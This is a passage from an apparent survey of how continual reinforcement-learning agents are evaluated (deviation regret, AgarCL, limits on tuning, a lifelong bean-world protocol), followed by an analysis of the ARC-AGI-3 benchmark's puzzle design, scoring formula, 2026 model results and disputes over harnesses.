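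$$\rho_T(\phi,\lambda,e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \phi(\sigma),\,h_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \sigma,\,h_{t-1}\right]\right)$$

Here λ is the agent, e is the environment, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before step t. The agent's learning rule σ determines its policy at each step, and the deviation φ replaces that policy with another. H is the number of steps the evaluator looks ahead, and γ discounts later rewards. Both expectations start from the agent's own history, so the comparison does not measure what would have happened if that history had been different.

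Bowling and Elelimy call an agent hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its deviation regret approaches zero for every deviation in the set. A simple choice is the set of all fixed policies the agent could follow. The agent then has to do about as well as the best fixed policy, averaged over the situations it has been in.

An example from Elelimy and colleagues shows the difference from ordinary regret. It has two states, here called rooms, and the agent starts in the rich one. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the rich room and 1 in the poor room, while moving between them carries a penalty of 10. With γ at ½ and no limit on the look-ahead, staying forever is worth 4 in the rich room and 2 in the poor one.

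Suppose an agent moves to the poor room on its first step, as an experiment, and stays there. The alternative policy is to always stay put. At the first step, the alternative is worth 4 and the agent's own behaviour is worth −10 + ½ × 2 = −9, a difference of 13. At every later step, both policies stay in the poor room, so the difference is zero. By contrast, moving at every step is worth −20 from either room.

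| Measure | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation regret, agent that moves once | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Deviation regret, agent that always moves | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Agent that moves once, compared with a life spent entirely in the rich room | 3.1 | 2.11 | 2 |

Deviation regret distinguishes between the agent that learned and the one that didn't. The comparison in the last row keeps penalising the first agent for not being in a room that it should no longer try to reach. Going back would be worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8, while staying is worth 2.

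That verdict depends on γ. Going back becomes worthwhile when

$$-10 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \tfrac{11}{12}$$

The same agent would then have lasting regret relative to the policy of returning to the rich room. An evaluator who chooses a short look-ahead does not penalize the agent for ignoring benefits that arrive slowly, so the choice has to depend on what the owner wants.

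Elelimy and colleagues tried the measure on PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections, controlling a simulated swimmer that never resets. They ran ten copies for 50 million steps each. All ten began to learn but had failed by about 20 million steps. A windowed average would also have shown this collapse. To find out whether the agents could have avoided it, the researchers saved each agent's network weights during training and used the saved versions as deviations. After the collapse, the best saved version almost always had a higher expected return than the agent's current behaviour from the same histories, so the network could represent a better policy. Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal only lost abilities, so a poor agent that never improved would have little regret against its earlier versions.

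### The objections

Bowling and Elelimy reply to the objection that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They argue that the agent's own record is enough to estimate it if the agent's choices are sufficiently random. Importance sampling reweights each stretch of experience by how much more or less likely the deviation was to produce the same actions than the agent was. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of regret approaches the true value if the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability c at every step.

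The guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data, but it is weak in practice when the look-ahead is long. A single weight can be as large as $c^{-H}$. With $c = 0.1$ and a look-ahead of only 20 steps, a weight can reach $10^{20}$, so a few rare stretches could dominate the estimate. A tester with a simulator can avoid this problem by saving the world's state and running both policies from it.

Another objection is that an agent following the deviation all along would have reached different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept this but deliberately leave that difference out of the measure. They ask whether the agent would have preferred the deviation in the situations it met, and they note that some existing methods for learning from another policy's data make a similar choice.

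A more serious objection, which Bowling and Elelimy call fair, is that deviation regret does not rank agents. In an example from Elelimy and colleagues, an agent's first move determines which game it plays for the rest of its life. Going left leads to rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always chooses rock, and going right leads to Go against a strong but imperfect opponent. Suppose one agent goes left and soon wins every game, while another goes right and, after a great deal of learning, wins most of its games. Lower regret would not show that the first agent is the better learner, because its problem was much easier.

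They reply that expected return does no better here. It would favour the agent that happened to go left over any agent that went right, however good a learner the second one was, even though neither knew anything when it chose. They think a partial ordering may be possible, but concede that leaderboards may still need expected return. Their reply shows a flaw in expected return, but it doesn't make deviation regret any more useful for ranking. In a simulator, the tester can at least start both agents in both games and compare them within each.

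Elelimy and colleagues also consider whether an agent could lower its regret by retreating to a place where there is nothing to learn. They propose letting the look-ahead H grow slowly over the lifetime, so that the agent eventually incurs regret for not leaving. If no available policy gets it out, they regard it as doing the best it can. That is reasonable for judging adaptation, but an owner would also want to know how the agent got stuck. The agent in the poor room permanently halved its reward rate, yet its deviation regret still went to zero. Evaluations should therefore record irreversible mistakes separately and report cumulative reward alongside regret.

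### AgarCL

Jelly Bean World has simple rules, and its rewards change on a schedule. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) presents AgarCL, a test environment based on the online game Agar.io, in which the agent's own growth changes the conditions it faces. The agent controls a round cell in a dish. The cell grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells, and it has to avoid larger ones. Viruses can break a large cell into pieces. The other players are bots with hand-written rules.

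A cell starts with a mass of 25 and loses 0.2% of its mass per second, so it has to keep eating. Its speed is $100/\text{mass}^{0.439}$, which makes a cell of mass 1,000 about five times slower than a new one. The agent's view also zooms out as the agent grows. If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent returns with a mass of 25, but the world continues and the other cell keeps the mass it gained.

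The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass, which makes total and average reward hard to interpret. If the loss of mass at death counts as a negative reward, the rewards add up to the current mass minus the starting mass of 25. An agent that dominated the dish for a million steps and has just died therefore has a cumulative reward of zero. A windowed average is close to zero for any agent of steady size, whether its mass is 30 or 3,000. Plotting mass over the whole lifetime avoids both problems.

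Mohamed and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, in the full game. The dish held 500 pellets, ten viruses and eight bots. Each algorithm had ten runs of 160 million frames each, and none learned an effective policy.

To find out why, the researchers built smaller tasks that isolate parts of the game. In six of them, the agent only collects pellets. The pellets lie along a square path in the first three tasks and are scattered in the other three. Within each group, the first task has no loss of mass, the second adds it, and the third also starts the agent at a mass of 1,000. With resets, all three algorithms roughly matched a human player on the simplest task. Loss of mass cut their scores to about half the human level. With scattered pellets and loss of mass, only PPO learned anything useful.

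The researchers then removed the resets, and no agent succeeded on the square-path tasks, including the one on which all three had matched a person. Once an agent lost sight of the path, it rarely found its way back, and there was no reset to return it to the start. The agents did better with scattered pellets, possibly because there was usually food in view. The resets had therefore been helping the agents explore, and a score from the version with resets would have overstated what the agents could do without them.

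Other small tasks added a single opponent or a virus. The agents never learned to grow reliably before confronting the opponent, even when it didn't chase them, and none learned to use a virus to break up a larger cell.

Mohamed and colleagues also checked whether the game requires continual learning. They used an easier version with 1,024 pellets that regrow five times as often, in which PPO learns a reasonable policy. They froze copies of the agent after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them keep playing. The frozen copies did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. With four bots instead of eight, freezing did not cause a collapse. These results are good evidence that the policies that collapsed needed to keep changing. They don't prove that every fixed policy would fail, because a longer or broader training run might have produced one that copes with every stage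 of growth.

In the same easier version, PPO did about as well on its own as with any of three continual-learning methods added: Shrink and Perturb, ReDo and Continual Backpropagation. These methods are meant to preserve plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning, by refreshing parts of the network during training. The usual protections against forgetting, such as EWC from the previous section, were unsuitable because they require known boundaries between tasks. Adding a recurrent memory to PPO did not consistently improve results in the small tasks either.

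The researchers conclude that exploration and working out which earlier actions led to reward are probably larger obstacles than lost plasticity. Results on the small tasks support this, since the agents failed at some of them before they had learned much that they could lose. The three methods may still help an agent that can already play the full game, but no such agent was available.

### Settings chosen with knowledge of the future

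Designers usually try many combinations of settings, such as learning rates and amounts of exploration, for the full length of the experiment and report the best one. If the agent is supposed to have only one lifetime, this leaks information about that lifetime into its settings. For example, if a designer runs the agent through all ten swaps in Jelly Bean World 20 times, each with a different learning rate, the best rate reflects the timing and severity of swaps that the deployed agent has not yet encountered.

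Mohamed and colleagues tried to avoid this in AgarCL. They reused the best settings from the reset-free version of their fourth small task, which has scattered pellets and no loss of mass, instead of tuning on the full game's 160 million frames. This keeps information from the full run out of the tuning, but poor settings could also explain the failures, since the small task has no bots or viruses and its best settings may not suit the full game.

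Mesbahi and colleagues propose a general rule. If the lifetime is n steps long, the designer may run each combination of settings for only the first k percent:

$$n_{\text{tune}} = \lfloor 0.01\,k\,n \rfloor$$

The designer picks the best combination of settings from these short runs, then starts new agents with those settings and scores them over all n steps. The experimenter knows how long the lifetime will be, but the settings cannot depend on what happens late in it.

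The researchers first applied the rule to DQN in two reset-free environments, each with a lifetime of ten million steps and a tuning period of 100,000. In Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls, and two entries of its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The tuning period includes about ten of the roughly 1,000 swaps in a lifetime. In Continuing Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole and the environment's rules never change. In both environments, the tuned agents learned quickly and then collapsed, whichever of three criteria the researchers used to pick the best settings. Changes in the environment cannot fully explain the collapse, since it also happened in Continuing Cart-pole.

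Short tuning runs favor settings that perform well early. In Catch, tuning on one percent of the lifetime chose a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime chose 0.0001. In cart-pole, one-percent tuning chose a tenth as much exploration as whole-lifetime tuning. In Jelly Bean World, the researchers tuned DQN on 20% of the lifetime so that tuning would cover both sets of item values. The tuned agent started better than one with default settings but did worse over its lifetime.

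SAC had similar trouble controlling a simulated four-legged body that had to switch from walking to running halfway through its lifetime. When tuned only on the start of the walking period, SAC walked better than with its default settings but then learned almost nothing about running.

Several methods for preserving plasticity reduced the damage to DQN, but their usefulness varied with the environment.

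| Addition to DQN | Catch, 1% tuning | Cart-pole, 1% tuning | Jelly Bean World, 20% tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals | Failed under two of the three selection rules | Consistently good | Worse than the other additions, and at times worse than plain DQN |
| Penalty for moving away from the initial weights | Good | Softened the collapse, then declined steadily | The most effective |
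| CReLU, which keeps half of the network's units active | Good | Good under one selection rule | Good at first, then collapsed after the third swap |
| PT-DQN, which combines a slow and a fast network | Good | Fairly steady under two selection rules | Helped |

*Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, found that all the algorithms did equally well when they were tuned over the whole lifetime. Recent continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones when tuning was limited. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide the difference that a test of continual learning is supposed to measure.

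Some of the collapse follows from the procedure itself. A sensible engineer who knew the agent would run for years would distrust settings that did best in a short trial, and would probably choose a lower learning rate. The rule proposed by Mesbahi and colleagues measures how well an algorithm performs when its designer has seen only the beginning of its lifetime. They don't recommend it for tuning real systems. Performance in Catch and cart-pole generally improved as k rose, so a tester can learn more from results at several values of k than from one.

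### A protocol for persistent lifetimes

Meinert and colleagues combine many of these precautions in a proposed benchmark that extends the idea of Jelly Bean World. The agent again walks through an endless grid of coloured beans, but it must also manage two bodily resources, satiety and hydration. Each starts at 100, falls by 0.1 per step, and lowers the reward only when it drops below zero.

There are four flavours of bean. One restores satiety, one restores hydration, and a bitter one reduces reward by 10 points. The salty bean adds 10 to satiety at once but takes 10 from hydration ten steps later, so it is useful only to an agent that has prepared for the loss. The agent can carry one bean, which lets it keep a hydration bean ready. Beans never regrow, so the agent eventually has to move to new regions, where the same flavours may have different colours. The agent also earns reward for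 standing in bands of light that drift across the grid, so it has to balance following the light against finding beans.

The agent gets no terminal signal, no reset and no notice when it enters another region. Meinert and colleagues want testers to record how the agent handles particular situations instead of giving it one overall score.

| Ability | Situation in the agent's life | What the tester records |
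|---|---|---|
| Keeping old knowledge while learning more | Old colours return and new ones appear | Use of old colours, and speed of learning new ones early and late in life |
| Remembering and reusing early experience | A resource falls below zero for the first time, long after the agent saw what the beans do | The first bean it eats, and the steps and losses until it recovers |
| Predicting consequences | A salty bean appears in an unfamiliar arrangement | Whether it eats the bean when recovery is at hand and refuses it otherwise |
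| Weighing outcomes | The agent needs food, water and light at once | The cost of unprepared salty beans, and the light it gives up to prepare |
| Planning | A shortage interrupts the pursuit of light | Whether it deals with the shortage in time and then returns to the light |

These measurements are easier to interpret than a total, but Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that they don't isolate single abilities. A good decision about a salty bean requires memory, prediction and a sensible trade-off. Two agents may also meet different situations, the same problem that prevents deviation regret from ranking agents. For example, an agent that always eats in time never has a shortage to recover from. Meinert and colleagues would treat its recovery time as unknown and report separately that it kept its resources up.

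One lifetime gives little idea of how much results vary, because each step depends on the steps before it. The protocol therefore uses several independent lifetimes, each with a new random seed for the world and a learner that starts from scratch. If an agent kept its knowledge from one seed to the next, the runs would instead test how it handles a sequence of resets. Testers should publish the world generator, its configuration and the run length beforehand, but keep the evaluation seeds from developers until the results are published.

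Held-out seeds stop an agent from memorising a particular map, but a developer can still train it on thousands of other maps from the same generator. That training may teach it either general skills or tricks that work only in this benchmark. Meinert and colleagues ask developers to disclose all earlier training and tuning. They suspect that an agent built on a large language model could solve the benchmark with frozen weights, relying mostly on what it learned beforehand. A small system that acquired the same behaviour during its scored lifetime would be stronger evidence of continual learning.

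Meinert and colleagues have not yet tested any agents on their proposed benchmark or calibrated how long a lifetime should last. A run has to be long enough for agents to cross several regions and meet old colours again after a substantial gap, but how long that takes depends on how the agents behave. Without bean effects, a resource takes 1,000 steps to reach zero, so a shorter run could end before an agent has faced its first shortage.

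## ARC-AGI-3 from design to near-perfect scores

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games without instructions, in March 2026. Four leading AI models scored below 1% at launch. In September, one model scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another.

The foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet started with Mike Knoop, describes the games and their scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a challenge suite with online scoring, as earlier sections use those terms. The agent gets no practice, and everything it does counts from its first action in a game. The models' weights stay fixed, so the models can adapt only through what they remember of earlier moves.

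### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to reproduce a picture shown in the top-left corner, which means lining up the container before dipping it, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. A person can find this out by pressing keys and watching. The games have meaningless code names because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

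Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. The designers avoided games that only scale up a single mechanic. An agent that understands the first three levels therefore still has something to learn on the fourth. It gets more warning than in novelty injection, because it can see that a new level has begun.

The games rely only on knowledge that the designers expect everyone to have: objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They don't use letters, numbers, pictures of keys, or green to mean "go". Each game also has to differ from the others. As a practical test, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

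The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models through an API. This carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the model companies' servers. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the foundation's own competition. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the private games are kept secret because companies could train on them if they leaked.

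Keeping some puzzles private had not been enough to protect the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which used static puzzles. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt never mentioned it.

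For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore gave the private games a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap between the two sets. The private games are also harder. This is a stricter held-out test than new levels from the same generator, but if a model does worse on the private games, a tester can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar mechanics and how much from greater difficulty.

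### Checking the games

The designers ran a random player through every game, because a puzzle that an agent can solve by luck does not test understanding. The player was not supposed to beat any level in 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial in a million steps. The designers used another million-step run to look for crashes and other faults. They also replayed recorded wins and losses to check that the same moves always gave the same result.

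A million steps is less than it sounds. If one attempt at a level lasts 100 steps, the random player gets 10,000 attempts. A level that it can win once in 10,000 attempts would still go unbeaten with probability

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

For a more precise check, the designers built state graphs. A program starts at the opening of a level, tries every valid action, and records each resulting situation as a point and each action as a link. When two routes lead to the same situation, it merges them. On a complete graph, the chance P that a random player wins from situation s is the average of its chances after each of the available actions A(s):

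$$P(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|}\sum_{a \in A(s)} P(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the situation after action a, and P is 1 at a win and 0 at a final loss. If the graph is too large to finish, counting every unexplored situation as a loss gives a lower bound, and counting it as a win gives an upper one.

The designers allowed at most one random win in 10,000 attempts. In their example, the first level of the game ls20, random play wins about 1 in 355 attempts, roughly 28 times the limit. Elsewhere they accept occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels, so the limit presumably applies only to later levels.

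To rule out the opposite fault, a game that is too obscure, the foundation paid members of the public to play the candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. When a game failed, its developer watched the recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised it.

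This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can. The public games are the easier ones, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists attempts and full solutions for each. They add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

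The threshold is also lenient. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26$$

so about a quarter of such games would pass. For a claim that the games are possible, two solutions are plenty. A claim that they are easy would need a higher bar.

### From actions to a score

The score measures action efficiency, or how few actions an agent needs to complete a level it has never seen, compared with people. Only moves sent to the game count, not reasoning or calls to software tools, so the score reflects how much experience an agent needs but not how much computing it uses.

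The baseline for each level is the upper median of the action counts of testers who completed it, which is the third-lowest count when four or five people finished. People who gave up aren't counted, so on a hard final level the baseline describes only the few who completed it.

Let $h_l$ be the human baseline on level l, and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent took. If the game has n levels and the agent completes the first k of them, the paper gives the level score S and the game score E as

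$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

A level the agent fails scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 counts three times as much, and so on. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

In a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions per level, an agent might finish the first four levels in 10, 20, 40 and 40 actions and fail the fifth.

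| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 1.9375 |

The game score is 1.9375/15, or 12.9%, although the agent finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would be 25%. If only completion counted, it would be 10/15, or 66.7%, which is the most any agent can score without finishing the fifth level. The paper uses five levels in its formula, even though the games have at least six. With six, the last level carries 29% of the weight instead of 33%.

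The formula and the text of the paper disagree about very efficient play. The formula squares the 1.15, so a level can score up to 1.3225, while the text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's current scoring documentation agrees with the text: an agent that beats the baseline can receive at most 1.15 for a level. The rule should therefore read

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

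Suppose an agent needs only 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 14 on the fifth. It scores 100% under the printed formula, because its surplus on the early levels makes up for the fifth, but 93.7% under the documented rule.

The foundation has also changed the baseline, which at launch was the second-best human player, and the limit on each level's score, which was 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player and the limit rose to 115% on 14 April. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice had put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so a baseline close to the best human run partly measured luck. The 100% limit also meant that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% overall.

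The foundation puts the net effect at about half a percentage point, which is large relative to launch scores below one percentage point. The launch figures therefore depend on the source. The four scores in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* range from 0% to 0.37%, and those in the revised paper range from 0.10% to 0.50%.

Testing a model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops it once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper treats the effect on scores as negligible because a level that takes five times the baseline earns only 4%, but this overlooks the later levels. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions on level 2 of the game above, where the limit is 50, and would then have matched people on levels 3 to 5. It would score 87% without the limit, but only 7% if reaching the limit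 ends the game. Agents that start slowly and then understand everything may be rare, but a test of adaptation should be able to recognise them.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, objects to the whole scheme. By this account, setting 100% human success against less than 1% for AI amounts to p-hacking, or choosing the analysis to get the desired result, because the metric guarantees people high scores and punishes anything below them. The headline did flatter people. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, by the company's estimate from the official logs. But the same rules that gave people 48% gave the best model half a percent on the semi-private games, and those games are not a hundred times harder. Most of the gap at launch must have come from the models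 or their harness.

### Results from March to December

At launch, the best of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs and found that the models often noticed what an action did but couldn't use that to understand the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never put the two together. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

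Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had previously beaten (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, one for each of two test setups. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's company designed.

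The foundation announced its year-end results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. The article gives a similar pair for Gemini 4 Argon, but only a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the high scores, listing 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Its table doesn't label the harness and has no Standard scores for these models, so the figures for all three in the middle column below come from Faisal's report.

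| Model (2026) | Original or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The results table doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% either, but the score is so far above 81.2% that it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

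GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves still to come. One note listed three adjustments to coloured parts of a mechanism, in the order it meant to make them. Opus 4.7 had never managed to work out a plan like this from the effects of single actions.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score hardly reflects this because level scores are limited to 1.15. Without the limit, an agent that used half as many actions as the baseline would score 4 on a level, since the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions is squared. Above human level, ARC-AGI-3 scores can no longer be used to tell which of two agents learns faster, and this is the part of momom2's complaint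 that has held up best.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to waste actions even on games they solved. If this holds generally, the difference between two models' scores comes mostly from how many levels each understands, and measuring efficiency adds less than the designers hoped. The efficiency measure still distinguishes these models from programs that solve levels by trying everything.

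An agent can be efficient in actions and still be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Systems built specifically for the benchmark compete separately. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, a team from Tufa Labs won with 12.58% on three hidden games. Their program was a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture, and it explored as many of those as it could. At least on the preview games, scoring well above the early language models required very little reasoning. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won again in this year's main competition, with 72.56%. The games were different, so the two scores don't measure the team's progress exactly.

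### What the harness remembers

The harness in the launch version of the test gave every model the same short prompt, carried its written replies forward from one turn to the next, and left everything else to the model. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI examined the recordings and found that two features of the harness made learning harder. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which it produces before replying, after each action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

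That window holds at most 42 frames, because each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 alone. If a model took as many actions, the start of the level would drop out of the window before the model finished.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarizes old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

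The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores aren't comparable because OpenAI's is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. With the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised its semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

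The foundation now tests under both conditions. ARC Prize's testing policy defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for all companies, and the Provider Adapter as one that allows features a company has built for managing long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, those features were compaction and keeping its hidden reasoning between requests. The foundation tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

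| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness is 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. Extra reasoning usually helps a lot with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to work out the game again on every turn, but it makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

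With reasoning turned off in the bottom row, there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller record of earlier moves. OpenAI turned on its two settings together, and the foundation's published table doesn't separate them either, so neither test shows how much each contributes.

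### Which score counts

The foundation originally held that the official leaderboard should use no special harness. It argued that a truly general system would not need outside help with a new task, just as a person can walk into the test centre and play. It also had evidence that tailored harnesses mislead. Researchers who knew three public games built harnesses for them, which the foundation then tested on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87. On another, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

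Later results on the public games support the same caution. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several systems with self-reported scores of 99% or more on these games, while the best official score on the semi-private games was 30.2%. ARC Prize also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

OpenAI replied that no test measures a model in isolation. Any harness involves choices about memory, and those in the original harness don't match how the company trains its models or how customers use them. Letting a model keep its own reasoning doesn't give it any information about the games. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every user of an API. He conceded that different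 settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are reported.

That seems the right place to draw the line. It excludes the Duke harness and allows compaction, but it doesn't settle which of the two official scores to quote, and OpenAI and the foundation favour different ones. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. The foundation still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to write down.

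To compare models with people, I would use the Provider Adapter score. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard score measures both how well a model learns the game and how well it writes notes to replace the reasoning it loses after each move. Note-writing is worth measuring, and it should matter more than the 99.9% to a buyer whose software discards a model's reasoning.

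The choice of harness changes which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness, but apparently trails it by about two with the Provider Adapter. A shared interface treats all companies alike, but it lowers some models' scores much more than others'. The gap between a model's two scores does not measure the full value of memory, as a comparison with a memory-cleared control would, because the Standard harness keeps the model's notes.

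The foundation also ran Astra in a third set-up, PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs first to find routes, then to handle fights, and then to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

### Training for the genre

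Keeping the games secret prevents a company from training on the answers, but it can still train on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't see what it trained on. The suspicion that a company had done this arose with Opus 5, which scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. The foundation credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers it also plausible that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public, could have paid people to annotate similar puzzles, or rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself in games of this kind. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Three preview games had been public since July 2025, which weakens the argument from timing.

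Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, is the best available check on whether Opus 5 became much better at unfamiliar games in general. If it had, it should have outscored other models there too. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

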